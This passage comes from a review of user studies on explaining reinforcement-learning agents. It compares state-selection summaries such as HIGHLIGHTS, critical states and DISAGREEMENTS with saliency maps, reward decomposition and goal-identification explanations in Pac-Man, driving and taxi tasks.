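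The second study used two driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. The better one crashed about once in 700 steps and the worse one about once in 640, but the worse one also failed in a few simple traffic situations. The researchers recorded 10,000 steps from each policy and kept the 10% of states with the largest best-minus-mean gap. They sorted these into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. For both policies, each of the 60 participants saw either these states, randomly chosen states or a one-minute recording.

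Afterwards, participants said how likely they were to take control in various situations, seven of them critical. Those who had seen the critical states said they were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups didn't distinguish between the policies. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but not significantly.

This is fairly good evidence that critical states help people recognise a worse policy. The evidence that people learn *when* to intervene is weaker, because the test combined all seven situations and the researchers name only two in which the worse policy fails. Participants who saw critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy, so a summary can raise trust in general while helping people see a difference between policies.

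### Adding an explanation of each decision

A clip shows what the agent did but not why. Huber and colleagues tried to explain why with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's decision. They assigned 133 people to four groups. Two groups saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and two saw clips of likely states drawn at random from the recording. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps.

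The agents were three deep Q-networks trained to play the Atari version of Pac-Man. One learned from the ordinary score, another earned rewards only for power pills, and the third lost 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. Participants chose the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and the researchers scored these choices against a key written beforehand. Participants also picked the better player in each of the three possible pairs of agents.

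| What participants saw | Object score | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Likely states | 1.50 | 54% |
| Likely states with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important states | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important states with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing participants important states significantly improved the object scores, with and without saliency maps. It also improved their choices between agents, but the difference was significant only without the maps. Saliency maps made no significant difference to either measure. Most participants never mentioned the maps when explaining their answers, and some found them hard to follow in a moving video.

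In these summaries, "important" meant a large action gap. Several of the nine actions in this version of the game overlap, and two of the three agents clearly neglected some actions. Huber and colleagues therefore distrusted the worst action's value and subtracted the second-best action's value from the best instead. But overlapping actions also affect the action gap, which should be zero whenever the best action has a duplicate. If an agent has rarely used one of the two, its network may give that action a lower value, creating a gap where none should exist. Grouping equivalent actions before scoring would avoid both problems where we can tell which actions are equivalent.

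*Reward decomposition* shows more directly which rewards drive an agent's choices. The agent learns a separate action value for each kind of reward and chooses actions by their sum. Suppose a driving agent is rewarded for staying in the right lane and for speed. Keeping right has a value of 6 for the lane reward and 1 for speed, while moving left has values of 2 and 4. The totals are 7 and 6, so the agent keeps right, and a bar chart of the four values shows that it does so because of the right-lane reward.

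*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined these bar charts with HIGHLIGHTS. After screening, 127 people did a motorway task and 159 did a Pac-Man task. They judged which of two rewards each agent prioritised, such as driving fast or being in the right lane. Half the groups saw important states, and half saw states sampled at random from play. In each half, some groups also saw the bar charts and others did not.

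The bar charts helped in both tasks. Showing important states rather than random ones helped significantly only in Pac-Man, and only without charts (p = 0.002). With charts, the choice of states made no significant difference overall, but it may have mattered when an agent's preferences were close. For a driving agent that received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants who saw charts were right 55% of the time with important states and 44% with random states, though the confidence intervals overlap.

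The task probably favoured the charts, because they display how much of each reward the agent expects, which nearly answers the question. Septon and colleagues make the same point, and add that the motorway may have offered too few kinds of behaviour for the choice of states to matter.

The experiments used advising importance on the motorway, where HIGHLIGHTS didn't help, and the action gap in Pac-Man, where it did. The game, the agents and the diversity rule also changed, so the results don't show that either formula is better.

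### What the comparisons isolate

Some explanations use importance without selecting any states. For example, ADESSE, the system that Schleibaum and colleagues built for taxi drivers, shows shaded arrows over a coloured map of predicted demand. Drivers can also see lists of the features behind each prediction.

In the user study, 28 people played a taxi game for twelve steps with ADESSE and twelve with LIME, a standard method that perturbs a model's inputs to estimate how much each one affects the output. LIME produced five saliency maps at every step. Participants rated ADESSE higher on every question about satisfaction and took 27% less time to choose a move with it. They also averaged 98.2 points with ADESSE and 90.2 with LIME. The paper's abstract presents this difference as a finding, but it was not significant (p = 0.08).

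This study does not show whether the shading helped, because ADESSE differs from the alternative in nearly everything a driver sees. Five saliency maps per move are also a weak baseline. Comparing ADESSE to a version with identically shaded arrows would have tested the importance score.

The other studies come closer to a test of the score, but several changed something else at the same time.

| Comparison | What differed | Did people do better? |
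|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir, HIGHLIGHTS and random clips | Choice of clips | Yes, in both experiments |
| Amir and Amir, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and HIGHLIGHTS | Diversity rule | Yes, for the hardest pair |
| Huang and colleagues, critical and random states | Importance and clustering | Yes, at deciding which policy to take control from |
| Huber and colleagues, important and likely states | Importance and diversity rule | Yes, in three of four comparisons |
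| Septon and colleagues, motorway, important and random states | Choice of states | No significant difference |
| Septon and colleagues, Pac-Man, important and random states | Importance and diversity rule | Yes, without bar charts |
| Septon and colleagues, with and without bar charts | Charts, and still images instead of videos | Yes, in both tasks |
| Schleibaum and colleagues, ADESSE and LIME | Almost the whole display | Faster, but no significant gain in reward |

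The clearest positive result is the comparison of plain HIGHLIGHTS with random clips, which the second experiment repeated with new participants. In Pac-Man, choosing clips by advising importance worked better than choosing them at random. This doesn't show that the action values were needed, because none of these studies tested a simpler rule, such as picking moments with a ghost nearby or moments just before the score jumped. Such a rule might have worked as well.

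None of these studies compared advising importance with the action gap on the same agents either. We could do so by using each formula to summarize one set of agents, with the same diversity rule, number of clips and clip length. To complete the comparison, we could add summaries made from random clips and from clips chosen by a simple rule based on game events.

### When two good agents look the same

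An accurate summary of one agent can still be of little use for comparing it with another. Two well-trained agents are likely to have the same important states and act correctly in them, so their clips look alike.

In our pit grid, two agents start in the far corner and move safely past the pit to the goal, but one first wastes ten moves on open floor. With γ = 0.9, the direct agent gets a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the other gets 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The top-ranked state on either route is a cell beside both the pit and the goal. If the agents enter that cell from the same side, clips of their last three moves are identical.

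Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, respond by choosing the states where two agents disagree. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, works as follows:

1. One agent leads, and the algorithm asks the other what it would do in each state.
2. Where their actions differ, the second agent follows its own policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. The simulator then returns to the point of disagreement, and the first agent carries on.
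4. When the simulations are over, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up.
5. The algorithm ranks the disagreements and shows the top ones, with both agents on the screen at once.

The ranking compares the states that the two agents reach at the end of their separate paths. It first rescales each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1, since the agents may use different scales. The value of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest action values there, and the importance of the disagreement is the difference between the values of the two final states. If the agents' highest action values are 0.9 and 0.8 in one final state and 0.3 and 0.4 in the other, the importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0.

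Looking a few steps ahead filters out differences that don't matter. One agent may overtake on the left and another on the right, and each may assign a low value to the other's choice, even if both end up in the same place. A score based only on the first move could rank this disagreement highly, although the difference between the final states is close to zero.

Amitai and Amir ran two user studies comparing summaries of disagreements between agents with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, using Frogger, a road-crossing game, and a simulated motorway. Participants were significantly better at identifying the stronger agent from the disagreement summaries. When the aim was to describe how agents differed, the disagreement summaries did no worse than HIGHLIGHTS. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of selecting different states, because the display changed too.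 Seeing two agents act in the same situation is probably easier to interpret than watching two separate videos, whatever rule selects the situation.

The method requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. It also compares two agents, so someone assessing a single agent needs another way to choose what to watch.

### Leaving out routine behaviour

Ranking by importance selects extreme states. The five clips in a Pac-Man summary may come from the most dangerous moments in 50 games, so a viewer can't tell from them how often such moments occur or how the agent spends the rest of its time. If one of the five clips shows Pac-Man being eaten, that doesn't mean a fifth of the agent's encounters with ghosts end badly. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes based their choice on a single event, and suggest that summaries convey how likely each state is.

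*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) widened the criteria for choosing clips. It uses several, including how often the agent meets a state, so that a summary can contain the agent's most common situations as well as its rarest. When a category already has k clips and a new candidate arrives, the method keeps the k of those k + 1 clips that differ most from one another.

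According to Huber and colleagues, these summaries helped people identify where an agent spends most of its time and where it needs more training, although advising importance measures neither.

Mixing criteria makes a video harder to follow. Sequeira and Gervasio found that viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of the agent's behaviour a clip was meant to highlight, so they added a step that decides how to present the clips. Labels such as "common situation" and "largest difference in value" would also help, because without them a viewer might mistake a routine moment for a critical one.

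### Dangers that the agent has not learned

HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own action values, so it summarizes an agent poorly when that agent has learned little. In our first example, advising importance beside the pit was much lower for the early learner than for a fully trained agent. A summary of the early learner could easily leave out its behavior beside the pit, which is what a viewer most needs to see.

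In Amir and Amir's first experiment, participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best-trained agent. The weaker agents' value estimates may have been too inaccurate for HIGHLIGHTS to select good moments, but these agents also had fewer skills to show.

Huang and colleagues' Pong study gives little support for relying on viewers to notice when an important situation is missing, such as the red light in their example. Leaving out a critical state did not significantly lower trust. Noticing an absence is hard, and a summary of ten states also leaves out many that the agent does consider critical. Viewers have to guess whether the agent failed to learn a missing situation or the summary had no room for it.

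Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents. Suppose three agents with the same rewards score the cell beside the pit, and only one has learned about the danger. If their scores are 1.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is about 0.77, well above the scores for open floor, which are at most 0.19. We can then place each agent in that cell and record what it does. This works only if at least one agent has learned about the pit. Otherwise, someone has to choose test situations from their own knowledge of the task.

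### User studies from 2025

HIGHLIGHTS was still a standard baseline seven years later. *From Actions to Words* (2025) develops written summaries of an agent's policy and compares them in a user study with HIGHLIGHTS, which it runs with the original advising-importance formula.

Other studies ask people about several agents, or several versions of one agent. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that 20 people answered questions about coordination better with summaries of how several agents coordinate their tasks than with a baseline summary. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants give feedback to an agent in a grid world with lava and coloured balls, then judge the resulting policy. A summary for that purpose has to show how the policy changed, which a ranking of the new policy's states alone doesn't do.

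A larger study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), tests whether people can work out an agent's goal. The researchers trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people one explanation of an agent's decision at a time and asked which goal the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

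| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Written description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The video was the only explanation that worked reasonably well across the goals. The reward chart helped mostly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only that agent had negative expected rewards. With the chart, accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. The saliency map did no better than guessing, which agrees with Huber and colleagues' finding for another kind of saliency map.

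Participants' ratings of how easy an explanation was to use, and how well they understood it, did not correlate with their accuracy. With the written description of the next action, people were less accurate when they felt more confident. The high satisfaction ratings for ADESSE are therefore weaker evidence that drivers understood the advice.

None of the four explanations ranks states by importance, so the study does not test HIGHLIGHTS directly. But its task, identifying an agent's goal, is a harder test for future summaries than picking the better of two players. A viewer can reject an agent after seeing it eaten once, without knowing its goal. To identify the goal, the viewer has to connect several decisions, and a few narrow escapes may look much the same whether the goal is to survive or to eat every dot.
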